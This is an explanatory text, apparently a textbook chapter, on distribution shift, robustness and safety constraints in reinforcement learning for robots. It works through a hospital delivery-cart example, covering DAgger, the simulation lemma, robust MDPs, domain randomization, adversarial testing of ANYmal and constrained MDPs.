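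Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the extra cost does grow with T² on some problems. Most real errors are recoverable, however, and this allows a smaller bound. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, that is 1.5 on the 300-step trip. For this bound, ε must be the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, therefore lets the learner drive, asks the expert what it should have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. In a hospital, a porter would have to supply the correct actions, and somebody would have to keep the cart from hitting people during these runs.

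Researchers have since disagreed about how serious the problem is without such help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the growth depends partly on what the learner optimizes. The bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows only in proportion to T under three conditions: training uses the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability; the expert is deterministic; and the learner uses the same network at every step. In their experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse once they scaled the reward for episode length.

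Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that imitation can do much worse in physical control. The earlier guarantees need a learner that usually picks exactly the expert's action, which is feasible if the choices are left, right and straight on. But a steering angle is continuous, so 4.98° when the expert chose 5° already counts as an error, which makes ε close to 1 and the bound useless. They proved that for some systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger in T than its error on the demonstrations, even if disturbances to the system die out on their own. In one of their simulations, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than every learned policy.

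Their systems are deliberate worst cases, and the walker experiment suggests that ordinary ones can be much easier. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in simulation, and that sufficiently varied demonstrations protect even simple imitators from the problem. For the cart, varied demonstrations would mean recording porters who sometimes start near the wall.

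### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this because the policy trains in states that its own actions lead to. If the simulated cart drifts towards the wall, the policy earns less reward and can learn to steer back. The self-caused shift reappears when the policy runs outside the simulator, because the simulator also makes a small error at every step.

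A classic result called the *simulation lemma* bounds how much a simulator's errors can compound. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived its tightest possible form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Suppose that, for any state and action, the simulator assigns at most a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong next states. After t steps of the same policy, the simulated and real distributions of states still overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.001, the overlap after 300 steps is at least 74%, so up to about 26% of the real cart's trips may have departed from anything the simulator predicted.

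The effect on return depends on how far ahead the return looks. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1 and count γ times as much as the previous step's. If the simulator gets the rewards right, the simulated and real returns of a policy differ by at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. At δ = 0.001, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a difference of 9, close to the original lemma's 9.9. At δ = 0.02, their bound allows a difference of 66, while the lemma allows 198, which is more than the highest possible return. If engineers pick the best policy in the simulator, its real return can fall short of the best achievable by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the return of the policy they chose and underestimate the return of the one they should have chosen.

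A simulator's errors matter only in situations the real machine encounters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in return between the simulator and the real machine as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the real machine's path. A simulator can therefore model stairs badly without harming the performance of a cart that never uses them. But training changes where the policy goes, so a simulator that was accurate for the old policy may be inaccurate for the new one. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives the example of a helicopter whose engineers fit a model to flights near the desired path. The policy learned from this model then flies into regions where the model is inaccurate, and controls the helicopter poorly there.

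The lemma is too strict for many physical errors, however. If the cart brakes from 2 m/s for a tenth of a second, it slows to 1.608 m/s with friction 0.40 and to 1.617 m/s with friction 0.39. These are different states, so without noise the two distributions don't overlap and δ = 1, even though a difference of about 1 cm/s hardly matters. A useful measure of a simulator's error has to depend on how far apart the states are.

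### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the part of distribution shift that comes from the simulator differing from the real machine and its surroundings. Measuring it by sending the same commands to both and comparing them moment by moment works badly for walking robots. Dao and Fern (2026) point out in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* that small differences soon grow into large ones, and that even two real runs with identical actions can diverge. After a few seconds, the real and simulated robots may be walking in the same way but with different feet on the ground.

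Miller and colleagues instead compared real and simulated measurements without regard to their order. They ran four sequences of commands, including running at 4 m/s and a series of random changes, five times each on a real Spot robot, then repeated the commands in simulation. They compared the joint positions, joint speeds and policy outputs using two measures.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, if work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For two lists of n single numbers, one can calculate it by sorting both lists, pairing them in order and averaging the differences:

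W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th smallest values in each list. If the cart's stopping distances are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.51 m in simulation and 0.50, 0.62 and 2.04 m in the hospital, the differences are 0.10, 0.17 and 1.53 m, so W = 0.60 m.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) converts each measurement x into a longer list of numbers φ(x), averages these lists over each collection, and takes the distance between the two averages:

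MMD = ‖average of φ(x) − average of φ(y)‖.

The differences that the MMD can detect depend on φ. Suppose a joint always turns at 2 rad/s in simulation, but on the real robot it turns at 1 rad/s half the time and 3 rad/s the other half. With φ(x) = x, both averages are 2 and the MMD is zero. With φ(x) = (x, x²), the averages are (2, 4) and (2, 5), and the MMD is 1. In practice, engineers use a formula that corresponds to a very long φ, so the MMD detects almost any difference in the shape of the distributions.

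Miller and colleagues used these scores to improve the simulator. A search program varied eight numbers that are hard to measure directly, two for joint friction and six for how much torque the knees can produce at different speeds. It tested ten candidates in each of 100 rounds to find values that made the simulated data resemble the real data. The team then retrained the policy in the corrected simulator, and the real robot's top speed rose from about 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. Because this speed was measured in real runs, the increase is good evidence that the score captured something important. Some of the gap between the simulator and the robot remained, as the simulator left out limits on the robot's power supply and the real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones.

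Dao and Fern simplified the method by dropping MMD as unnecessary and averaging the Wasserstein distances calculated separately for each joint. Less than five minutes of data from a real four-legged robot was enough to correct the simulator and substantially reduce how far the robot drifted off course, even when it walked on two legs. Comparing joints separately ignores how they move together, but Dao and Fern argue that the errors they wanted to correct barely affect this.

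The Wasserstein distance also appears in theoretical work. *PolySim* (2025), which trains humanoids in several simulators at once, uses it to bound the gap, and *SPiDR* (2025) uses it to bound the amount of unsafe behaviour on the real machine.

A small average gap between simulation and reality is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that the simulator is perfect except that it omits the soapy floor the cart encounters on one trip in 1,000, where it needs 2.04 m to stop instead of 0.51 m. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real stopping distances is then only 1.53/1,000 m, or about 1.5 mm, but the cart would still hit anyone who stepped out in front of it on the soapy trip. This distance also covers only what the engineers logged, which for Spot did not include people nearby.

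### Shift or bad luck?

Some accidents happen without distribution shift. Even on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a cart moving at 2 m/s needs 0.41 m to stop, so it will hit somebody who steps out 0.3 m ahead of it. If the simulator includes such events about as often as they really happen, the policy was trained for these conditions, and the collision is a result of training that balanced this risk against speed.

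A policy can also fail in situations that the training distribution covers but that it never met in training. Kenton, Filos and colleagues studied this with small computer games in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019). In one game, an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal without stepping on a square of lava. The researchers trained agents on a limited number of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same random generator, so there was no distribution shift. Agents that played the training levels perfectly still walked into lava on some of the new ones. Agents trained with a standard method did so even after training on 1,000 levels.

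Delayed dangers were harder to avoid. In a second game, the agent had to jump over lava and could not correct a bad jump in mid-air. According to a summary by OATML, the research group, it could take about five steps for the agent to land in the lava. Averaging the decisions of several separately trained networks had reduced deaths in the grid game but made no significant difference here. A cart that brakes too late on a slippery floor has a similar problem, because it makes the fatal decision well before the collision.

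These experiments used small networks and few levels by today's standards. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grid levels, and Boston Dynamics trained Spot's policy on more than a million simulations. Adding levels from the same generator works well against this kind of failure, but it does not help the cart on the soapy floor if the generator never produces friction below 0.4.

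To tell distribution shift from bad luck, engineers can run the finished policy on fresh simulated trips and compare its accident rate with the real one. This is difficult when there are few accidents. If the simulator predicts one collision a month across the fleet, chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of months, but five or more in only 0.4%. The circumstances of an accident can reveal a shift sooner. A single collision is enough if the logs show that the floor's friction was 0.1.

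## Robustness: keeping performance when conditions change

The cart's maker cannot know every floor the cart will run on, but can decide in advance how much variation it should handle. *Robustness* means keeping the return high across an *uncertainty set*, the range of possible worlds that the designer wants a policy to handle. Each world is one complete set of transition probabilities. For example, every floor might have a friction coefficient of 0.5 in one world and 0.1 in another. Calling a policy robust means little without specifying the set, since a cart that is robust to friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.6 can still hit people on a soapy floor.

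### A fast route and a slow one

Suppose the cart can reach a ward by two routes. The fast one has a sharp bend, where the cart slides into the wall if the floor is wet. The slow one avoids the bend. The returns are:

| Route | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average with 5% wet floors | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | −50 | 7.0 | −50 |
| Slow | 7 | 6 | 6.95 | 6 |

If w is the share of wet floors, the fast route's average reward is 10 − 60w and the slow route's is 7 − w. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so at an estimated w of 5% it picks the fast route, whose average is 0.05 higher. The slow route is better when w exceeds 3/59, or about 5.1%. If a hospital estimates 5% but the true share is 6%, it will train its cart to take the worse route.

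Wrongly taking the slow route loses at most 3 points per trip, when the floors are never wet, while wrongly taking the fast route can lose up to 56. This difference is the main argument for planning around the worst case when the probabilities are uncertain.

The worst-case choice also depends on which worlds are in the set. If w could be anything from 0 to 100%, the floors are always wet in the worst world, and the slow route is clearly better. If the designer is sure that w never exceeds 5%, the worst world has w = 5%, and the fast route is better again, even though the cart slides into the wall on one trip in twenty in that world. A robust policy guards against the worst world in the set, but each world is still scored by its average result, so the policy may accept some very bad trips.

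### Planning for the worst world

Let J(π, P) be the average return of policy π in the world with transition probabilities P, and let U be the uncertainty set. A *robust MDP* is the problem of finding the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ].

The designer chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent then chooses the world in U where that policy does worst, and the designer wants the policy that does best against this opponent. The idea dates back at least to 1973, according to Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out much of the theory. Journal versions of both papers appeared in 2005.

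Their method changes one step of the ordinary calculation. Let the *value* V(s) of a state be the return that the best policy collects from that state onwards. The ordinary *Bellman update* calculates it from the values of the states that might come next:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ].

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount on later rewards. One can start from any guess and apply the update to all states repeatedly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) shows that each round shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to remove 99% of the error.

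The worst-case update lets the opponent choose the probabilities:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ] ].

U(s,a) is the set of next-state probabilities that the opponent can choose from when the policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the cart is choosing its route and the chance of a wet floor is between 2% and 10%. The opponent picks 10% for both routes, which gives a value of 4.0 for the fast route and 6.9 for the slow one. The cart takes the slow route, so the value of this state is 6.9. The updates for earlier decisions, such as whether to come to this floor of the hospital, then use that value.

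This update gives the right answer only if the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. This assumption is called *rectangularity* because a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical position. It makes the opponent's problem an ordinary MDP whose actions are choices of probabilities.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst world for one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this using a map of places joined by one-way links. The policy has no decisions to make and earns a reward each time it returns to its starting place, so the worst world is the one that keeps it away longest. In this set of worlds, the longest possible absence would be a tour that visits every other place once before returning. Finding the worst world would therefore show whether the map contains such a tour, and no known method can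 determine that quickly for all maps.

Most physical uncertainties violate the rectangularity assumption. A robot's mass is the same wherever it stands, so an opponent that makes the robot heavy in one state should have to keep it heavy in all of them. A rectangular set lets the mass change at every step, which makes the plan too cautious. Suppose cleaners wash exactly one of two corridors each night, and the cart must drive through both. Driving fast returns 10 in a dry corridor and, with a gentler bend than before, 4 in a wet one. Driving slowly returns 7 in a dry corridor and 6 in a wet one. Driving fast through both corridors therefore always earns 14, and driving slowly through both earns 13. But a rectangular set also includes a night when both corridors are wet, on which driving fast earns 8 and driving slowly earns 12. The worst-case update therefore makes the cart drive slowly and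 lose one point every night, even though both corridors are never wet on the same night.

Iyengar acknowledged that the assumption is not always appropriate. Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledged a related compromise. They built the set as if the probabilities stayed fixed over time, because that makes them easier to estimate from data. They then solved the game as if the opponent could change the probabilities at every step, because that version is easier to solve. This compromise can overstate the expected cost but not understate it.

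On small problems, robustness adds little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm takes longer than the ordinary one by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and the accuracy required. However, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that each worst-case update can take too much computation to be practical. A robot also has too many possible states to list. The Spot policy of Miller and colleagues receives 48 numbers, and if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations. Robot makers therefore use training methods that approximate the worst-case problem or replace it with an easier one.

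### Where the uncertainty set comes from

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a record of past states and actions to build a region that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The policy with the highest worst-case return over this region will achieve at least that return in the real world, with the same confidence.

If 50 of the cart's last 1,000 trips had wet floors, the 95% region for w runs from roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. At 6.4%, the fast route averages about 6.2 and the slow route 6.9, so the robust cart takes the slow route. It is this cautious because it has data from only 1,000 trips. With a million trips and the same share of wet floors, the region would narrow to 4.96% to 5.04%, and the cart would take the fast route.

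The guarantee depends on future conditions resembling those in the recorded data. If the hospital changes its cleaning schedule, the true share may fall outside the region. More data from the old schedule would make this worse, because it would shrink the region around a share that no longer applies.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets that contain every distribution p close enough to an estimate q, where closeness means that

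Σ p(j) log( p(j)/q(j) )

stays below a chosen limit. This sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. With an estimate of 5% wet floors and a limit of 0.01, the set includes shares of up to about 8.4%. But if the estimate gives wet floors a probability of zero, the sum is infinite for any p that includes them, so no limit, however generous, lets a wet floor into the set. For this reason the formula needs an estimate that gives every outcome some probability. Somebody still has to think of wet floors before an algorithm can prepare for them.

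### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization*, which Boston Dynamics used for Spot, is a much simpler method:

1. Engineers choose which physical properties to vary and over what range.
2. At the start of each simulated episode, the simulator draws a value for each property.
3. The policy runs in that world until the episode ends.
4. The learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to increase the average return over many such episodes.

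The ranges can be wide. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with floor friction between 0.2 and 1.1, body parts up to 30% lighter or heavier, commands delayed by 20 to 60 milliseconds, and a push every five seconds that changed its speed by 1 m/s.

Domain randomization uses the chosen ranges as its uncertainty set, but it maximizes average performance over the set rather than the minimum. It therefore also depends on the designer giving each world a sensible probability. On the two-route problem with 5% wet floors, it picks the fast route, as ordinary training does.

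The 60 m corridor trip, on which somebody steps out 0.6 m ahead one time in twenty, shows how much this matters. Suppose the friction coefficient is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the cart's top speed is 3 m/s, and the cart cannot tell how slippery the floor is. At speed v, it stops in time only if the friction is at least v²/(2 × 9.81 × 0.6), or v²/11.8. For speeds at which it stops in time on some floors but not others, its average return is

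−60/v − 50 × (v²/11.8 − 0.1)/0.4.

The first term is the travel time. The second is the average collision penalty, 1,000/20 = 50, multiplied by the share of floors that are too slippery. The return is highest at about 1.41 m/s. At that speed, the cart cannot stop in time on floors with friction below 0.17, about 17% of the floors it trained on.

The cart still hits people on soapy floors, even though they were in its training set, because driving faster on the other floors gives it a higher average reward.

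### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* comes closer to the worst-case objective by using a second neural network as the opponent. In RARL, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the opponent pushes the simulated robot with forces up to a fixed limit. RARL trains the robot's policy to increase its return and the opponent to reduce it. Training alternates between them, first updating the policy for a while with the opponent frozen, then the opponent with the policy frozen. The opponent thus learns to exploit the current policy's greatest weaknesses. ATLA, a related method, trains an opponent to alter the policy's sensor readings within a small margin.

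The uncertainty set is whatever the opponent may do, so the designer has to choose its limits. The policy learns little extra if the limits are too tight, and learns extreme caution or nothing at all if they are too loose. As an example of this balancing, the opponent in Chen and colleagues' maze and car-racing tasks stayed inactive for at least the first 40,000 steps, and afterwards applied no force at least a quarter of the time.

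An opponent that chooses the cart's floor would always choose friction of 0.1. The cart would learn to drive at 1.08 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 0.6 m on that floor, and would never hit the person. But the trip would take 55 seconds on every floor, including dry ones where 25 seconds would be just as safe. Many hospitals would accept this delay for clean sheets but perhaps not for blood.

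The method also relies on the opponent, a neural network, to find the conditions in which the policy performs worst. If the opponent misses them, the policy appears more robust than it is, and nothing in the training reveals the error.

### Online adaptation

A cart that could tell how slippery the floor is would not have to choose between speed and safety in this way. *Online adaptation* gives the policy an estimate of its current conditions. A common design works as follows:

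1. Engineers train the policy in randomized simulations and give it the true friction, mass and so on as extra inputs, so that it learns different behaviour for different conditions.
2. They train a second network to estimate these numbers from the last fraction of a second of sensor readings and actions. The simulator knows the right answers, so it can supply them for training.
3. On the real machine, which has no access to the true numbers, the second network feeds its estimates to the policy many times a second.

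The weights of both networks stay frozen, unlike those of a policy that keeps learning after sale. Some policies combine the two networks into one with a memory. Chen and colleagues tested a version of ATLA with a memory of its last 100 steps, which lets it detect a persistent sensor error and compensate for it.

Grand-Clément gives a small example of how much adaptation can help. A decision-maker chooses repeatedly between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The same action is right every time, but the decision-maker doesn't know which. Without memory, the policy with the best worst-case return is to choose at random, which earns the reward half the time. A policy with memory chooses at random once, then uses the result to choose correctly every time after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first policy has a return of 24.9 and the second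 49.3, against a maximum of 49.7.

For the cart, the gain is also large:

| Cart | Speed | Average return | Share of training floors where it would hit the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for the best average | 1.41 m/s | −51 | 17% |
| Trained for the worst floor | 1.08 m/s | −55 | None |
| Adapts, with a perfect estimate of friction | 1.08 to 2.43 m/s | −34 | None |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the friction estimate being perfect. If the estimate is 10% too high, the cart drives slightly too fast everywhere. It then needs 0.66 m to stop, hits everybody who steps out 0.6 m ahead, and has an average return of about −83, the worst of all. The engineers can fix this by making the adaptive policy robust to errors in its estimate. If the cart acts as if the friction were 20% lower than the estimate, it stops in time even when the estimate is up to 25% too high. When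 the estimate is accurate, this margin lowers the average return by only about 4 points, to −38.

Adaptation also assumes that recent experience reveals the condition in question, but gentle braking reveals little about friction. If a cart brakes at 1 m/s² without slipping, that shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.10. Checking that the floor is safe for 2.4 m/s requires braking at 4.9 m/s², and the cart may skid during the test. Conditions must also change more slowly than the estimate. A cart that moves from a dry corridor to a soapy one briefly keeps its old speed because its friction estimate has not yet updated.

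All three methods depend on the ranges in the simulator. On a floor with friction of 0.05, the cart trained for the worst case needs 1.2 m to stop from 1.08 m/s. The adaptive cart might slow down further, but its estimator was never trained on such a floor and could easily estimate the friction at 0.1.

### Small disturbances that toppled ANYmal

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich tested how well domain randomization had protected the walking policy of ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. The policy was one of the most capable of its time. It had a memory of recent steps, had been trained for places such as caves and snowy mountains, and had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. It rarely failed in the field.

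In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to find sequences of small disturbances that would make the robot fall. The network could add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own tilt, change the speed command and, in simulation only, apply light forces to the feet. An ordinary ANYmal walking on flat ground indoors already has tilt errors of almost 3°, and these tend to grow on rough or slippery ground.

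The policy failed on flat ground in simulation and on the real robot, where an automatic stop triggered before the robot hit the floor. When the researchers limited the tilt errors to 2°, the robot stayed upright. Within the limits, no single kind of disturbance could topple it, but any two kinds together could.

Random testing had missed this kind of weakness. The researchers also studied a simpler walking policy, which kept the simulated robot upright in 1,000 trials of each of four standard push tests. The learned disturbances made the robot fall every time, using forces no larger than those in the tests. The researchers then invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to make the robot fall within five minutes, and only three succeeded.

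Domain randomization helped but was not sufficient. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons could withstand larger forces than one trained without them, but it still failed under a learned sequence of pushes within the same 100-newton limit. Training had hardly ever produced pushes in that order, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With only four possible directions for each push, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 pushes.

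This is strong evidence that the policy could fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often such a robot falls in use. Each disturbance was realistic in size, but the policy's good record suggests that disturbances seldom occurred in a harmful order by chance. Shi and colleagues consider the risk non-negligible because the real estimation errors were so similar in size to the disturbances. A deliberate attacker could choose a harmful order, but would need some way to influence the robot's sensors or commands.

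Retraining made the competition policy more robust. The researchers replaced 5% of its random disturbances with learned ones and continued its training in simulation. A new opponent then failed to topple it even with tilt errors of up to 5°, and the real robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost it. The retrained policy still followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

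But retraining repairs only the weaknesses that the opponent has found. In a deliberately simple demonstration, the researchers let an opponent push a robot running the basic policy to one side only, then retrained the policy on those pushes. A new opponent that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing it the other way. The failure to find a weakness in the competition policy is encouraging, but it proves little about other kinds of weakness. For example, the tests did not disturb the 208 height measurements that the policy uses to detect the ground.

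Controllers that aren't learned can have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot that walked using model predictive control.

The researchers first tried standard adversarial training, in which the opponent minimizes the policy's return. This opponent could not make the robot fall. It made the robot walk badly, with large torques and poor speed control, because that reduced the return more than a fall did. The opponent succeeded only when the researchers rewarded it for causing falls and other dangerous events instead. An engineer who had trained against the standard opponent might have concluded that the policy was robust, which would have been fairly accurate for the return but not for safety.

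### How much robust methods gain

Chen and colleagues' RobustRLlib is a much broader test. Researchers usually test a new method on their own tasks and against the kind of shift it was designed for, which makes methods hard to compare. RobustRLlib puts 17 robust methods and six standard ones behind the same interface and tests them under 273 combinations of task, type of shift and severity. In most tests, the team trained each method five times under its usual conditions, froze the policy, and ran it for 20 episodes under each shift. A score of 0 roughly represents random behaviour, and 100 a strong policy in normal conditions.

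The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard methods under 220 of these shifts, at four levels of severity. For the simulated walkers, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Both groups of methods scored lower at the most severe level than at the mildest. The robust methods scored higher than the standard ones at every level, but their advantage narrowed from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe.

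The narrowing is consistent with the cart calculations. On the walkers, domain randomization used changes of up to 10% in training, so only the mildest test level was within its uncertainty set. The method has no guarantee at the other levels. Wider training ranges might have preserved more of the advantage, but they would probably have reduced performance somewhat in normal conditions.

Part of the robust methods' advantage comes from the standard methods they build on, some of which are stronger than others. One family, which learns from recorded data and generates imagined futures to train on, beat the average standard method by 9.8 points but its own starting method by only 2.5, which could be due to chance. Methods that train in disturbed simulations showed a clearer gain of 6.6 points over their own starting methods. The two versions of ATLA had about two and a half times as much training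 as the standard method they build on. This follows ATLA's original settings, but the extra training may also have helped.

A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict which disturbances it handled best. Among the methods that learn in simulation, the version of ATLA with a memory, which trains against false sensor readings, also did best when the robot's actions were disturbed. Domain randomization of physical properties did best against delays in carrying out commands. A maker therefore has to test methods against the changes its product is likely to meet, rather than rely on their descriptions alone.

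Combinations of shifts were much harder to handle. Chen and colleagues tested two methods, the strongest that learns in simulation and the strongest that learns from recorded data, on a one-legged hopping robot and a robot arm that pushes an object. For the hopper, they changed friction, mass and motor strength together and added pushes, motor noise and a delay. With everything combined, both methods' scores fell below half their normal level.

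The delay alone reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds, although it lasted only one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds. The hopper fell because its corrections came too late. Changes in physical properties lowered the arm's score the most, followed by moving the goal by 25 cm, which lowered it by about a quarter.

The hopper's result is more worrying than the arm's because its combined test was more realistic. The hopper's body parts varied from 81% to 117% of their normal mass, which a real robot could match by carrying a load. The arm's parts varied from 3% to 3,200%, a range no real arm would experience. The hopper's result also supports Shi and colleagues' finding, two years earlier, that combined disturbances expose weaknesses that single ones miss.

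In the last test, Chen and colleagues trained an existing vision-language-action model, π0.5, on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then ran it in simulation under eight kinds of shift. It kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. That blur changed the images by just 13%, while a brightness change that altered them about seven times as much did almost no harm. The size of an image change is therefore a poor guide to how much performance drops.

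This result comes from one simulated task, and the score measures how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery went in. But a smeared or badly focused lens is a common fault, far more likely in a hospital than a change in gravity, and randomizing friction and mass does not prepare a robot for it.

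## Safety as a constraint, and how to keep it under shift

A single score can hide accidents. For example, an opponent trained only to lower ANYmal's return never learned to make it fall. Designers can avoid this problem by counting accidents separately. The *cost* is a number that records unsafe events, such as 1 for each collision, and a *safety constraint* is a limit on the cost.

An MDP with such a limit is called a *constrained MDP*. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If J(π) is the average return of policy π, C(π) its average total cost and d the budget, the problem is

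max over π of J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A penalty in the reward also discourages collisions, but the designer must choose its size in advance, and the right size depends on how often people step out. With a constraint, the designer chooses how many collisions are acceptable, and training adjusts the penalty to meet that limit. A hospital can probably judge a limit of one collision per 10,000 trips more easily than a penalty measured in seconds of delay.

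The disadvantage is that the policy earns no extra reward for staying below its budget. If the budget allows the policy to hit somebody on one trip in 10,000, and doing so saves time, the policy with the highest reward will hit people that often.

### How training sets the price of a collision

Most training methods turn the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose size changes during training. They maximize

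J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, they update the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)).

Here η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the cart makes its usual 60 m trip on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, somebody steps out 0.6 m ahead on one trip in 1,000, and the limit is one collision per 10,000 trips. The cart can take 20 seconds at its top speed of 3 m/s and hit that person, or take 24.7 seconds at 2.43 m/s and stop in time. Driving slowly adds 4.7 seconds to each trip and prevents an average of 0.001 collisions per trip, so it is the better choice once the penalty for a collision exceeds about 4,700 seconds.

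If the collision penalty starts at 1,000 and η is 100,000, the cart drives fast and the penalty rises by 90 per update. After about 42 updates, the cart slows down and has no collisions, so the penalty falls by 10 per update until driving fast is the better choice again. From then on, the cart drives fast in about one update in ten, and its average collision rate is exactly one in 10,000.

However, the maker ships only one of these policies. If training stops at the wrong moment, the frozen policy drives fast on every trip and has ten times as many collisions as the budget allows. A real network changes more gradually than this, but the maker still has to check the final policy's collision rate separately.

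The Lagrange multiplier method works for ordinary constrained MDPs because of *strong duality*. Under mild conditions, the best score with the right multiplier equals the best return available within the budget, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The cart achieves that return by driving fast on a random tenth of trips.

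Another method, CRPO, does not use Lagrange multipliers. It changes the policy to reduce cost when the estimated cost is above the budget, and to increase return otherwise.

### Three strengths of constraint

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three common kinds of safety constraint, and a limit on average cost is the weakest. If c is the cart's stopping distance minus its distance to the nearest person, a positive c means the cart can no longer stop in time.

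| Strength | Rule | For the cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | The average total cost is at most d | At most 0.05 collisions per trip on average |
| Probability | At every step, c ≤ 0 with probability at least p | It can stop in time with 99.9% probability at each step |
| Never leaving a safe set | c ≤ 0 at every step, without exception | It can always stop in time |

The first rule suits quantities that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The rule doesn't suit injuries, because a safe trip doesn't compensate for one on which the cart hurts somebody.

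A cart can meet a limit on average collisions and still fail every time in a rare condition. Suppose that each training episode is an emergency stop in which a person steps out 1 m ahead of a cart moving at 2.5 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the cart stops in 0.53 m, but on a soapy floor with a coefficient of 0.1 it needs 3.19 m. If 2% of episodes have soapy floors, the cart averages 0.02 collisions per episode, which is within a budget of 0.05, but it hits the person on every soapy floor, still moving at 2.1 m/s. Whether the cart stays within budget also depends on the mix of floors in training. In a hospital where 10% of the floors are soapy, the same cart would have twice as many collisions as the budget allows.

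An average also doesn't show how serious each accident is. At 2.1 m/s, an 80 kg cart has about 170 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits someone at that speed in 2% of episodes, the impact energy averaged over all episodes is 3.4 joules, the same as for a cart that hits someone at 0.29 m/s in every episode. Both carts meet the same limit on average energy, but only the second meets a rule that at least 99% of episodes stay below 10 joules.

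A constraint that keeps the probability of failure low at each step can still allow a much higher probability of failure over a whole trip. If the cart has a 99.9% chance of being able to stop in time at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 26% chance of being unable to stop in time at some point during a 300-step trip. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez therefore also list constraints on the probability that a trip's total cost exceeds a threshold.

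Under the strictest rule, the cart must be able to stop within 1 m on every floor in the uncertainty set, including the soapy one. This limits its speed to √(2 × 0.1 × 9.81 × 1), or 1.40 m/s. The 60 m trip then takes 43 seconds instead of 24, even though the slower speed prevents a collision on only 2% of floors. A component that overrides the policy can enforce such a limit, but this keeps the cart safe only if the limit is right.

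This rule also depends on an assumption about how close to the cart people can appear. If someone can step out 0.3 m ahead, the highest safe speed is 0.77 m/s, and if people can appear at any distance, the cart cannot safely move at all. Any guarantee that a machine will never hurt people therefore requires assumptions about what those people do.

### A constraint that holds in every world

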